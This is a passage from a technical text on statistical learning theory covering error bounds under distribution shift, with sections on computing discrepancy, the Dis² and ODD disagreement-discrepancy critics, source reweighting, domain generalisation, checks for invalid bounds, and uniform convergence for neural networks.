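A third quantity is the change, from source to target, in the probability that two classifiers are both wrong. For two classifiers h and h′, the average of their errors equals half the probability that they disagree plus the probability that both are wrong. Subtracting this identity for the source from the same identity for the target splits the change in average error into a change in disagreement, which can be estimated from unlabelled data, and a change in joint mistakes. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) uses this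 split to bound the average error of a classifier drawn at random from a weighted class. When the distributions are identical, both changes are zero, whereas λ is twice the lowest error in H. The paper notes that the change in joint mistakes also cannot be estimated without target labels. In the overview table by Redko and colleagues, 16 of the 24 entries for learning bounds have such a term.

### A use in the theory of chain-of-thought reasoning

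*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sample bound to language models that answer a question in several steps. In its example, a fixed rule breaks 7 × 26 into 7 × 2, 10 × 14, 7 × 6 and 140 + 42. A model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can then answer a kind of question absent from its training data.

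They split the expected loss into two parts, one of which is the loss on the final question when all earlier steps have been answered correctly. This part is a target error, where the source distribution produced the training questions and the target distribution is that of the final questions reached through correct steps. Intermediate steps help if those final questions resemble the training questions more closely than the original questions do.

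For losses between 0 and M that obey the triangle inequality, an appendix bounds this part by the training loss, an empirical discrepancy, three complexity terms, a counterpart of λ and the confidence term 9M√(ln(6/δ)/(2m)). This is the three-event method with all samples of size m, which gives the factor 6 + 3 = 9. Zhang and colleagues draw a separate unlabelled source sample for the discrepancy. Adding up failure probabilities does not require this sample, but it helps a single application of McDiarmid's inequality because no example then appears in two terms. With three samples of 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the single application reduces the confidence term from 0.139 to 0.064.

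Using the bound in practice would require a sample of the final questions, which can be produced only with correct answers to all the earlier steps. The two-sample bound does not cover the other part of the loss, which arises when the model's own mistakes lead it to a different final question. Zhang and colleagues prove that this part can reach the maximum loss M even when the target error is zero, unless the loss, the model and the rule that generates the steps all respond only moderately to small changes in their inputs.

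## Computing the discrepancy and combining labelled samples

The two-sample bound contains the empirical discrepancy disc(S, T), and computing it means searching over pairs of classifiers. Any pair h, h′ can serve as a detector that guesses "target" for points where the two disagree and "source" where they agree. The detector errs on a fraction 1 − d_T(h, h′) of the target points and a fraction d_S(h, h′) of the source points. If e is the average of these two error rates, then

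d_T(h, h′) − d_S(h, h′) = 1 − 2e.

The largest target-minus-source difference therefore comes from the pair whose disagreement best separates the two samples. Exchanging the two guesses covers the opposite difference.

### Nine points on a line

In this example, five source points and four target points lie at positions 1 to 9. Two threshold classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds. From left to right, a running sum increases by 1/4 at each target point and decreases by 1/5 at each source point.

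| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | S | S | T | S | T | T | S | T | S |
| Running sum | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |

For any interval, d_T − d_S is the change in the running sum across it. The discrepancy is therefore the running sum's highest value minus its lowest, counting the starting value of 0. Here it is 0.20 − (−0.40) = 0.60. The thresholds 2.5 and 8.5 give this value because they disagree on all four target points and two of the five source points.

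A local search can miss this pair. The thresholds 4.5 and 6.5 disagree on two target points and no source points, which gives 0.50. Moving either threshold past one point lowers the value to 0.30 or 0.25. A search that stops at 0.50 underestimates the discrepancy by 0.10, which makes the limit on target error 10 percentage points too low. An inexact search can only underestimate the discrepancy, because the discrepancy is a maximum over pairs and any one pair gives a lower bound. A valid calculation needs the exact maximum or a proven upper bound on it.

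Mansour and colleagues give a running time of order (m + n)^(2k) for enumeration with half-spaces in k dimensions. With 12,000 points, that is about 2 × 10¹⁶ steps in the plane and more than 10⁸¹ in ten dimensions. They also note that computing the discrepancy is closely related to minimising error when no classifier fits the labels, which is hard for half-spaces. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy*, Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2018) replaced the 0-1 loss with the hinge loss, a convex substitute, and relaxed the search further. The running time was still of order (m + n + k)⁸, which they found prohibitive for 400 points in the plane.

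A common shortcut compares how often a single classifier predicts +1 on each sample. On the nine points, the largest difference is 0.40, well below the discrepancy. Kuroki and colleagues point out that there is no known bound on target error in terms of this quantity.

### Fixing one of the two classifiers

The search becomes ordinary classification if one member of the pair is fixed. Kuroki and colleagues fix it at h_src, the classifier in H with the lowest true source error, and call the result the source-guided discrepancy:

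sup over h in H of |d_tgt(h, h_src) − d_src(h, h_src)|.

To compute the source-guided discrepancy from samples, label each source point with the prediction of h_src and each target point with the opposite prediction. If H contains the negative of each of its members, the discrepancy is 1 minus the smallest sum of error rates that any one member of H achieves on the two relabelled samples. It never exceeds the full discrepancy, and it can replace disc in a bound of the same form as Theorem 8 of Mansour and colleagues, though that theorem's three unknown quantities remain.

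In an artificial example with two candidate sources, the source-guided discrepancy was 0.27 for the first source and 0.49 for the second. The single-classifier shortcut gave 0.69 and 0.49. The classifier trained on the first source made no errors on the target, and the one trained on the second had a target error of 0.49, so only the source-guided discrepancy ranked the sources correctly.

The theorems of Kuroki and colleagues do not cover these computed values. Their algorithm replaces the unknown h_src with a trained classifier and minimises the hinge loss, which may not give the smallest 0-1 error. Even an exact search would need a larger allowance for sampling error, because the trained classifier depends on the data and the allowance has to cover every pair of classifiers in H. For thresholds, this raises the complexity terms from 0.016 to 0.025 for the source sample and from 0.035 to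 0.056 for the target sample, compared with an h_src fixed by the source distribution.

The disparity discrepancy, which dates from 2019, fixes the classifier under study instead. With h* as the classifier that attains the joint error λ, the triangle inequality gives

R_tgt(h) ≤ R_tgt(h*) + d_tgt(h, h*)
≤ R_src(h) + [d_tgt(h, h*) − d_src(h, h*)] + λ.

Because h* is unknown, the bound replaces the bracket with its largest value over all h′ in H. On the nine points, this value is 0.35 for the threshold at 3.5, while the largest value over all pairs is 0.60. The bound is still a guarantee if the search is exact or gives an upper limit, λ is included, and the allowance covers choosing h from the data.

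### Dis² and ODD

For neural networks, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, search for the second classifier by gradient descent. Their method, Dis², trains a "critic" to agree with h on the source sample and disagree with it on the target sample. Let Δ̂ be the critic's target disagreement minus its source disagreement. The resulting bound is

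R_tgt(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ̂ + √((4/m + 1/n) ln(1/δ)/2).

For the running example, the last term is 0.037 at δ = 0.05. The bound has no complexity term. It relies instead on the assumption that the critic's disagreement discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling rule. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because the true labels are not chosen in response to h. They also assume that both domains share one labelling rule. The confidence term requires h to be independent of the points used for evaluation. If the assumption concerns the critic's true disagreements, the critic must also be independent of those points. Training it on a separate sample ensures this.

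The assumption about the critic can fail. In the earlier example of the clinic with a reversed scale, every threshold on the score has a true disagreement discrepancy of zero, so any discrepancy measured with a critic from this class is sampling noise. On almost every pair of samples, the formula would bound the target error of the threshold at zero below 10%, but that threshold is wrong on every target example, and we cannot detect this from unlabelled data.

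*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) changes how the critic is trained. Where the two domains overlap, Dis² rewards the critic both for agreeing with h and for disagreeing with it. ODD trains a second classifier to tell the domains apart and gives less weight to disagreement on target points that resemble source points. Its bound also assumes that h's errors within the overlap make up no larger a share of the whole target domain than of the whole source domain. A change in the input distribution alone can violate this assumption. If the overlap holds 20% of the source and 60% of the target, and h errs on 10% of the inputs there in both domains, its errors in the overlap amount to 2% of the source and 6% of the target.

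Mishra and Liu compared the two methods on image and text benchmarks with δ = 0.01. The critic used either the network's internal features or its logits, the scores it assigns to the classes. The table covers networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, which make the features of the two domains look alike.

| Method and critic inputs | Mean gap between limit and true accuracy | Share of limits that held |
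|---|---|---|
| Dis², features | 0.284 | 100% |
| ODD, features | 0.254 | 98.9% |
| Dis², logits | 0.153 | 98.9% |
| ODD, logits | 0.119 | 93.4% |

With domain-adversarial training, the limits based on logits held in only 75% of cases for Dis² and 73% for ODD. Methods that estimate accuracy from the network's confidence had smaller gaps, between 0.07 and 0.11 without domain-adversarial training, but overestimated accuracy in most cases. Dis² and ODD are therefore more cautious, but their stated 99% confidence depends on assumptions that sometimes fail.

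The loss used to train the critic is another source of error. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that minimising the losses in Dis² and ODD need not maximise the disagreement discrepancy, even with unlimited data and unrestricted critics. The best unrestricted critic disagrees with h exactly where the ratio of target to source density exceeds 1. For the Dis² loss in the form they analyse, minimising the loss at a single input gives a cutoff of 2(K − 1)/K for this ratio, where K is the number of classes. The cutoff is 1 for two classes but 1.8 for ten. With ten classes, a region with 20% of the source and 30% of the target would contribute nothing to Δ̂, although disagreeing there would add 0.10.

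Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this defect, and in almost 80% of their test scenarios it gave a larger discrepancy than the earlier losses did. Even for two classes, this kind of consistency gives no guarantee for a restricted class of critics trained on a finite sample.

### Reweighting the source points

A trainer can also try to reduce the discrepancy by giving the source points unequal weights w₁, …, w_m, which are non-negative and sum to 1. For each region a on which two classifiers in H disagree, let w(a) be the total weight of the source points in it and T(a) the fraction of target points in it. Mansour and colleagues find the best weights with a linear program, which minimises ε subject to

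−ε ≤ w(a) − T(a) ≤ ε for every region a.

Regions that contain the same sample points give the same constraints, so the program is finite. But for half-spaces, the number of constraints can again grow like (m + n)^(2k).

On a line, the discrepancy is smallest when each source point's weight is the fraction of target points that lie between it and the next source point to its right. This assumes that no target point lies to the left of all source points. In the nine-point example, the source points at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 receive weights 0, ¼, ½, ¼ and 0, and the discrepancy falls from 0.60 to 0.50. No other weights do better, because the gap between the source points at 4 and 7 contains half of the target points.

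A low discrepancy after reweighting is weak evidence that the domains are similar. If the source and target distributions in the running example are identical, the rule still lowers the measured discrepancy from about 0.03 to about 0.0025 by matching accidental gaps between points. Only about 1,700 of the 10,000 source points keep a positive weight. With fixed weights of these sizes, the weighted error would vary about as much as an ordinary error rate on 1,400 examples.

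The shorter two-sample proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the weighted training error of h*. This step fails when the weights are chosen from the data, because each weight then depends on many sample points and the mean of the weighted error may not equal R_src(h*). For example, if h* errs only on the source point at 4, its training error is 0.2 with equal weights and 0.5 with the chosen weights. The proof's comparison of disagreements on the two samples is unaffected, since it holds for any weights.

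If the weights depend only on the inputs, the labels remain independent given the inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted error of h* exceeds its mean given the inputs by at most √(Σwᵢ² ln(1/δ)/2), which is 0.032 in the no-shift example. That mean still needs an upper limit, such as a known cap on label noise. Another approach is to choose a weight function w(x) using separate data and treat it as fixed. If w is the ratio of target to source density, and each input has the same label probabilities in both domains, the mean weighted error equals the target error.

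In practice, the density ratio has to be estimated. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) accounts for the error in the ratio separately from the sampling error. One of its schemes raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the largest weights but matches the target less closely. Its finite-sample results require a bounded ratio, so the source must cover every region where the target has positive probability.

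### Labelled examples from both distributions

Suppose that someone labels the n target points. The trainer can then minimise a weighted error,

R̂_α(h) = αR̂_T(h) + (1 − α)R̂_S(h),

where R̂_T and R̂_S are the training errors on the two samples and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on target error. Its mean is R_α(h) = αR_tgt(h) + (1 − α)R_src(h). Replacing one target example changes R̂_α(h) by at most α/n, and replacing one source example changes it by at most (1 − α)/m. The squares of these limits, summed over both samples, come to

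V = α²/n + (1 − α)²/m.

Symmetrisation works as before, because each example changes places with a ghost example from its own distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H therefore satisfies

R_α(h) ≤ R̂_α(h) + αR_n(H) + (1 − α)R_m(H) + √(V ln(1/δ)/2),

where R_n(H) refers to target samples and R_m(H) to source samples. To reach the target error, write R_tgt(h) = R_α(h) + (1 − α)(R_tgt(h) − R_src(h)). The last difference is at most disc + λ, so adding (1 − α)(disc + λ) to the right-hand side gives a limit on R_tgt(h).

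For thresholds, treating the two complexity terms as one weighted sum of random signs gives a smaller value, about 1.60√V. At δ = 0.05, the total added to the weighted training error is then

2.82√V + (1 − α)(disc + λ).

The next table minimises this expression for m = 10,000 and n = 2,000.

| disc + λ | Best α | Added at best α | Added with target data only | Added with source data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
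| 0 | 0.17 | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.128 |

Setting the derivative at α = 1 to zero shows that source data lower the added amount only if disc + λ is below 2.82/√n, the amount added with target data alone. This rule ignores differences between the two training errors, which also affect the bound.

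The limit on disc + λ has to come from outside knowledge. If we instead estimated the largest value of R_tgt(h) − R_src(h) from the same labelled samples, the rule for thresholds would always choose α = 1, because the allowance for sampling error alone is at least 2.82/√n. If the trainer uses only source data to choose the threshold, the 2,000 labelled target points can serve as a test set, and the Hoeffding bound on the target error is the error on those points plus only 0.027.

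The trainer must also fix α before seeing the labels, or can choose among eleven values from 0 to 1 afterwards by giving each value δ/11, which raises the confidence term from 1.22√V to 1.64√V.

The best weight is different for estimating the error of one fixed classifier. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar work out the simpler problem of estimating a target mean from a source average with variance v_S and a target average with variance v_T. If the two true means differ by at most g, their worst-case squared-error criterion gives

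α = (v_S + g²)/(v_T + v_S + g²).

For a classifier with 8% error on both samples and g = 0.02, the formula gives α = 0.92, compared with 0.28 in the table. A single error rate varies much less than the largest deviation over a class, so there is less reason to accept bias from the source data.

### Pooling the samples

Simply merging the samples corresponds to α = n/(m + n). The complexities satisfy

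(m + n)R̂_{S∪T}(H) ≤ mR̂_S(H) + nR̂_T(H).

To prove this, fix the signs and split the sum over all m + n points into its source and target parts:

sup_h [Σ_S σᵢh(xᵢ) + Σ_T σᵢh(xᵢ)] ≤ sup_h Σ_S σᵢh(xᵢ) + sup_h Σ_T σᵢh(xᵢ).

The classifier can differ between the two samples on the right-hand side, but must be the same for both on the left-hand side. Averaging over the signs gives the result. For thresholds, the pooled complexity is 0.0145, and the weighted average of the separate complexities is 0.0191.

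A bound computed on the pooled sample limits the error on a mixture of the two distributions, (mR_src(h) + nR_tgt(h))/(m + n), but the target error can be higher than that limit. If a threshold has a pooled training error of 5%, for example, the expected-complexity bound limits its mixture error to 7.6%. Target examples make up a sixth of the pool, so this limit alone would allow a target error of 45% if the source error were zero.

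### Many source distributions

Sometimes no target sample exists at training time. A hospital group may have labelled data from several hospitals and want a classifier for one that has not yet joined. Learning theorists call this domain generalisation, and their bounds treat each domain's distribution as a random draw. Suppose there are N source domains with b labelled examples each, and let L(h) be the true error of h averaged over the distribution that generates domains.

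Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound in two steps. The first step pools all Nb examples and limits the average true error on the N observed domains. Symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality both allow the examples to come from different distributions, as long as they are independent. The second step treats the domains themselves as a sample of size N. In the notation used here, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

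L(h) ≤ average training error + R̂_{Nb}(H) + R̂_N(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2Nb)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

The term R̂_N(H) is the complexity computed on one example from each domain. For threshold classifiers, with ten domains of 1,000 examples each and 95% confidence, the four added terms are 0.016, 0.417, 0.044 and 1.404. Their sum exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative.

A single step gives a smaller bound. Treat each domain together with its b examples as one observation, whose value for h is the training error on that domain. These N values are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have mean L(h). The usual argument then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

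L(h) ≤ average training error + R_N(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

The complexity of the domain averages is at most R_N(H), because the average over examples can move outside the supremum. In the same example, the added terms come to 0.80. Reducing them to 0.10 would take about 800 domains, and more examples per domain would not reduce them in this formula.

Both bounds assume that the observed domains are drawn independently and that the unseen target comes from the same distribution over domains. They bound the average error over targets, not the error on a particular one. To cover a single new domain with probability 1 − κ, Li and colleagues replace a bound A on L(h) with A + √(A(1 − κ)/κ). Markov's inequality gives A/κ, which is smaller whenever it is below 1. For A = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, Li and colleagues' bound is 0.72 and Markov's is 0.50. Their approach becomes useful when there is separate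 reason to believe that errors vary little between domains.

The experiments by Li and colleagues support the general direction of the theory but not its numerical bound, which is far above 1 with three training domains. They trained linear classifiers on three domains at a time and chose the strength of regularisation using either held-out examples or a held-out domain. On PACS, a set of photographs and drawings, using a held-out domain instead of held-out examples raised accuracy on the unseen domain from 70.6% to 74.3%. It raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4% on wildlife photographs and made almost no difference on another benchmark.

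Better algorithms may not help much without further assumptions. In *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) conclude that no method can significantly outperform plain error minimisation in the settings they study. Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute the poor results of current methods to a lack of training domains and prove a lower bound on the number of domains any algorithm needs.

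Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, proposed a bound that depends on the geometry of the space in which a network represents its inputs. They assume that all domains share one labelling rule, that the curvature of this space is at least some K > 0, and that each unseen target's density relative to the average of all domains has a mean square of at most C. The bound also requires that a classifier's error differ between two domains by no more than their Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one domain into the other.

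Under these assumptions, replacing one of the N domains changes the largest deviation by at most √(8(C − 1)/K)/N. For any loss between 0 and 1, the change is at most 1/N even without geometric assumptions, so the new confidence term improves the bound only if K exceeds 8(C − 1). With five equally likely domains that do not overlap, C is 5 and K would have to exceed 32. The complexity term of Wang and colleagues contains the true errors on the source domains, so it also needs an upper bound before anyone can compute it.

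The requirement on the Wasserstein distance fails for thresholds with the 0-1 loss. Suppose every true label is +1 and two domains lie close to −0.01 and 0.01. The distance between them is about 0.02, but the threshold at zero has error 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The curvature term therefore does not apply to the classification bounds derived here, though the limit of 1/N still applies.

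Wang and colleagues tested the effect of curvature by representing images on spheres of different radii. A smaller radius (higher curvature) reduced the gap between training error and error on the unseen domain in most cases, but not when the unseen domain was the photographs in PACS. In the theory, shrinking a given representation does not help by itself, because distances become smaller but the error changes more per unit of distance, and the two effects cancel.

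## Checking a bound for invalid steps and uninformative values

A bound is invalid if some step in its derivation does not apply, so that it may fail on more than a fraction δ of samples. It is uninformative if it holds but is too large to rule out anything of interest. Validity is worth checking first, because most mistakes make a bound smaller and therefore more attractive.

### Seven checks in order

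1. Find out when someone chose the class H. The warning sign is a description of H that contains something taken from the sample, such as a feature picked because it correlated with the labels, or a weight limit equal to the norm of the trained weights. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, mention an extreme version common among students: a class that contains only the trained classifier. Its complexity is zero.
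2. Compare m with the number of patients, users or documents behind the data. If m is larger, some examples share a source and are probably dependent. Cropped or rotated copies of an image do not count as new examples either.
3. Apply the formula to a class that fits every labelling. The complexity term should be 1, because R̂_S(H) = 1 and 2R̂_S(G) = 1. A value of ½ suggests that someone added R̂_S(G) only once. A value of 2 suggests 2R̂_S(H), which is valid but wasteful.
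4. Repeat that test with the definition of complexity that produced the reported number, and check that the coefficient in the bound compensates for labels 0 and 1 or a factor of 2/m. A class with one member should have complexity 0. A value near 0.008 at m = 10,000 reveals an absolute value in the definition.
5. Look for a complexity computed from the sample next to the confidence term √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). That term belongs to the expected complexity. The combination is valid only if the computed value limits the complexity on every sample, as a VC formula does.
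6. List every statement that has to hold and every class, margin or model that the analyst could have selected. The symptom is an undivided δ beside a search.
7. For a limit on target error, look for target labels. If there are none, the analyst has either dropped the joint error λ or replaced it with an assumption.

The following constructed example fails all seven checks. A clinic has 10,000 patient records, four for each of 2,500 patients. An analyst tries ten sets of features, each with its own class of small decision trees, and keeps the set with the lowest training error, 5%. The chosen class has complexity 0.06 on all the records and 0.12 on one record per patient. The software uses labels 0 and 1, so it prints 0.03 for all the records. The analyst mistakes this for R̂_S(H), halves it to get R̂_S(G), and adds the result once to the training error, along with a confidence term of 0.012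 for δ = 0.05. The analyst then reports 7.7% as the limit on the error at a second clinic.

| Correction, applied in turn | Complexity term | Confidence term | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.012 | 7.7% |
| Use δ/10 for the ten classes | 0.015 | 0.016 | 8.1% |
| Count patients instead of records | 0.030 | 0.033 | 11.3% |
| Add 2R̂_S(G) | 0.060 | 0.033 | 14.3% |
| Convert to labels ±1 | 0.120 | 0.033 | 20.3% |
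| Allow for estimating the complexity | 0.120 | 0.098 | 26.8% |
| Split δ between two events | 0.120 | 0.104 | 27.4% |
| Add the terms for the second clinic | 0.120 | 0.104 | 27.4% + disc + λ |

The first correction is enough only if the ten feature sets were listed before anyone saw the data. The second treats each patient's average error as one observation. Splitting δ is unnecessary, because Koltchinskii's single application of McDiarmid's inequality already makes 26.8% a valid limit for new patients at the first clinic.

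A low error on new data would not show that the analyst's method is valid. If the true error happens to be 6%, the figure of 7.7% is correct by luck. Rerunning the whole procedure on coin-flip labels is a better test, because every classifier then has a true error of ½ and a valid 95% limit falls below ½ on at most 5% of runs. With a complexity of 0.06, the lowest training error on such labels averages 0.47. The analyst's formula then gives about 0.497 on average, which is too low. The test would miss an analysis whose only mistake was adding R̂_S(G) once instead of twice, because the factor of 2 is unnecessary when the labels are coin flips.

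### When a valid bound is uninformative

On a balanced binary task, a coin toss has an error of 50%, so a bound of 50% or more is uninformative. If the classes are unequal, the bound must be below the error of always predicting the most common class. For example, if 25% of the clinic's patients relapse, predicting "no relapse" for everyone has an error of 25%, so a bound of 27.4% does not show that the decision tree is any better. With ten equally common classes, guessing has an error of 90%. Many papers call a bound "non-vacuous" if it is below 100% or below the error of guessing, which is a low standard.

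### Neural networks that fit random labels

For large neural networks, the bound for the whole class fails even that standard. The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on true labels and then, with the same settings, on random ones. Four of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The fifth was trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracies without explicit regularisation.

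| Network and data | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |
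| Inception V3, ImageNet | not given | 99.53% / 59.80% | 95.20% / 0.11% |

Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the fraction of corrupted labels, while training error stayed at zero.

A class that fits every labelling of the sample has R̂_S(H) = 1, because for every pattern of signs some h in H makes Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) equal to m. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the complexity is about 1 for the binary versions of their tasks. One random labelling is good evidence for this, because at m = 50,000 it estimates the expected complexity to within about 0.012 with 95% confidence. Heuristic training can often miss the minimum training error, but a network with zero training error has reached it. The resulting bound on true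 error exceeds 1 whatever the real labels are.

They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can take any values on n distinct points in d dimensions. The network first projects the inputs onto a line along which they are all distinct. Each of its n hidden units is zero up to a cutoff and then rises linearly, with one cutoff just before each point. The output at the first point depends only on the first unit's weight, the output at the second only on the first two units' weights, and so on, so one can choose these weights one at a time. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, the construction needs 102,352 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

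The usual regularisation methods did not change these results much. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, although the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels. Without any regularisation, Inception V3's test accuracy on the true ImageNet labels fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

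The random-label experiment counts against the idea that training reaches only a small part of the class, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the reachable part were simple, the gap between training error and true error would be small for random labels too. Since true error on random labels is high, training error would also be high. Training might still reach a much smaller class when the labels are real, and much of the later research looked for one.

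### Limiting the norm of the weights

A norm limit can bring the complexity below 1. Linear scores with weight norm at most Λ and inputs of length at most r can fit every labelling of m points with margin ρ only if rΛ/ρ is at least √m, which is 100 when m = 10,000.

However, a small norm does not by itself indicate a good classifier. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method. A wavelet transform of the images raised the norm of the solution from 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%. The transform also changes the length of the inputs, so the two norms are not directly comparable in the bound. More generally, Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding one fixed function to every member of a class of scores leaves its complexity unchanged. A ball of weights around any point w₀, chosen in advance, therefore has the same complexity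 as a ball of the same radius around zero.

Bounds for deep networks use this freedom by measuring the distance of the weights from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change with m. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as m^(−0.43), but the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and two published bounds that depend on weight norms grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, quadrupling the sample cuts the test error by 45% and multiplies the bounds by at least 2.6. The bounds scaled better with m when training used larger batches.

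Newer norm bounds can also be enormous. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed a norm bound from 2023 for ordinary image classifiers and got about 3 million on MNIST and 4 × 10¹⁹ on CIFAR-10. Both values are uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Uniform convergence on the classifiers that training reaches

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better description of the class could help. They discarded a set of samples with total probability at most δ and kept only the classifiers that training returns on the others, which gives the smallest class any such argument could use. The tightest uniform bound is the largest |R(h) − R̂(h)| over every pairing of these classifiers with the remaining samples, when the discarded set is chosen to minimize this value.

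The simplest example is linear. Each input has two parts. The first is x₁ = 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second, x₂, consists of D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, which carry no information about the label. One gradient step from zero gives the weights w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ.

On every example, w₁ contributes 4m‖u‖² = 4 to the margin. On a training example, w₂ adds about 32, because that example's own noise is one of the terms in w₂. On a new example, w₂ adds only random noise with a standard deviation of about 32√(m/D). With m = 10,000 and D = 10 million, that standard deviation is about 1, and the true error is about 0.00004.

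Reversing the sign of x₂ in every training example gives a new sample S′, which has the same distribution as S because Gaussian noise is symmetric. But the classifier trained on S gives the points of S′ margins of about 4 − 32 = −28, so it misclassifies all of them. Discarding unlucky samples does not help, because S and S′ both remain with probability at least ½ if δ is at most ¼. For such a pair, the classifier's true error is close to 0 and its error on S′ is 1, so the tightest uniform bound is close to 1.

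A trained neural network behaved in the same way. It had 100,000 hidden units and was trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Yet it misclassified every point in a second sample, made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have small irregularities around the training points. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

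This argument concerns the absolute deviation. On S′ the training error is far above the true error, whereas Φ(S) measures how far the training error can fall below the true error. In the example, every classifier that training returns has a small true error, so Φ(S) for this class is small on every sample. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover one-sided bounds, and Ebtekar and colleagues add that a one-sided version is impossible.

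The Rademacher bound still fails in the example. If we reverse the noise on a random half of the sample and train on the result, the new classifier errs on almost exactly that half of the original sample. The reachable classifiers can therefore produce almost any pattern of errors, so R̂_S(H) is close to 1. The finite-set classifiers had the same problem when all labels were negative. The norm formula fails too. The weights have length about 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the margins are about 36, so the complexity term is about 1.9 for every m.

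### Replies and later work

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second classifier that depends less closely on the sample. The trained classifier's gap equals the surrogate's gap, plus the difference between the two classifiers' true errors, plus the difference between their training errors. A good surrogate has slightly higher training error than the trained classifier but a much smaller gap.

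In one example, inputs are strings of 60 random bits, and the label depends on whether at most half of the bits are ones. The learner returns a rule that is correct except on the reverse of each training string. This rule makes no training errors and almost none on new strings, but it is wrong on the entire reversed sample. The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training string and averages over all ways of filling them in. Its average true error is unchanged, while its error on the reversed sample drops to about 2^(−k). Massart's lemma limits the complexity of the surrogate class. With 10,000 examples, the bound on the average gap is 0.10 for k = 20 and below 0.0001 for k = 30. The construction requires complete knowledge of the learner, so it does not show how to find a surrogate for an arbitrary trained network.

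Their other example is linear regression with more features than examples, where the minimum-norm solution fits noisy responses exactly. No class that contains this solution with probability above ⅔ has a useful two-sided bound. Negrea and colleagues use the minimum-norm fit to the noiseless responses as the surrogate. Under suitable conditions on the features and the true coefficients, uniform convergence holds for the surrogates, and the expected error of the original solution approaches the noise variance, the lowest possible value.

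Ebtekar and colleagues settled a question about one-sided bounds that Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro had left as a conjecture in 2020. In their regression model, a few features carry the signal and a very large number of others have little variance. Among all weight vectors no longer than the minimum-norm solution, the largest excess of true error over training error grows without limit in expectation, even though learning succeeds. Bounding only this excess is therefore not a general remedy, at least for norm balls and squared loss.

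A uniform bound has to cover the worst classifier, even if such classifiers are very rare. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, studied linear classifiers that fit the training data under two Gaussian models, with few examples relative to the dimension. All but an exponentially small fraction of these classifiers have nearly the same true error. This result applies to a classifier drawn at random from those that fit, and the one that training finds may be atypical.

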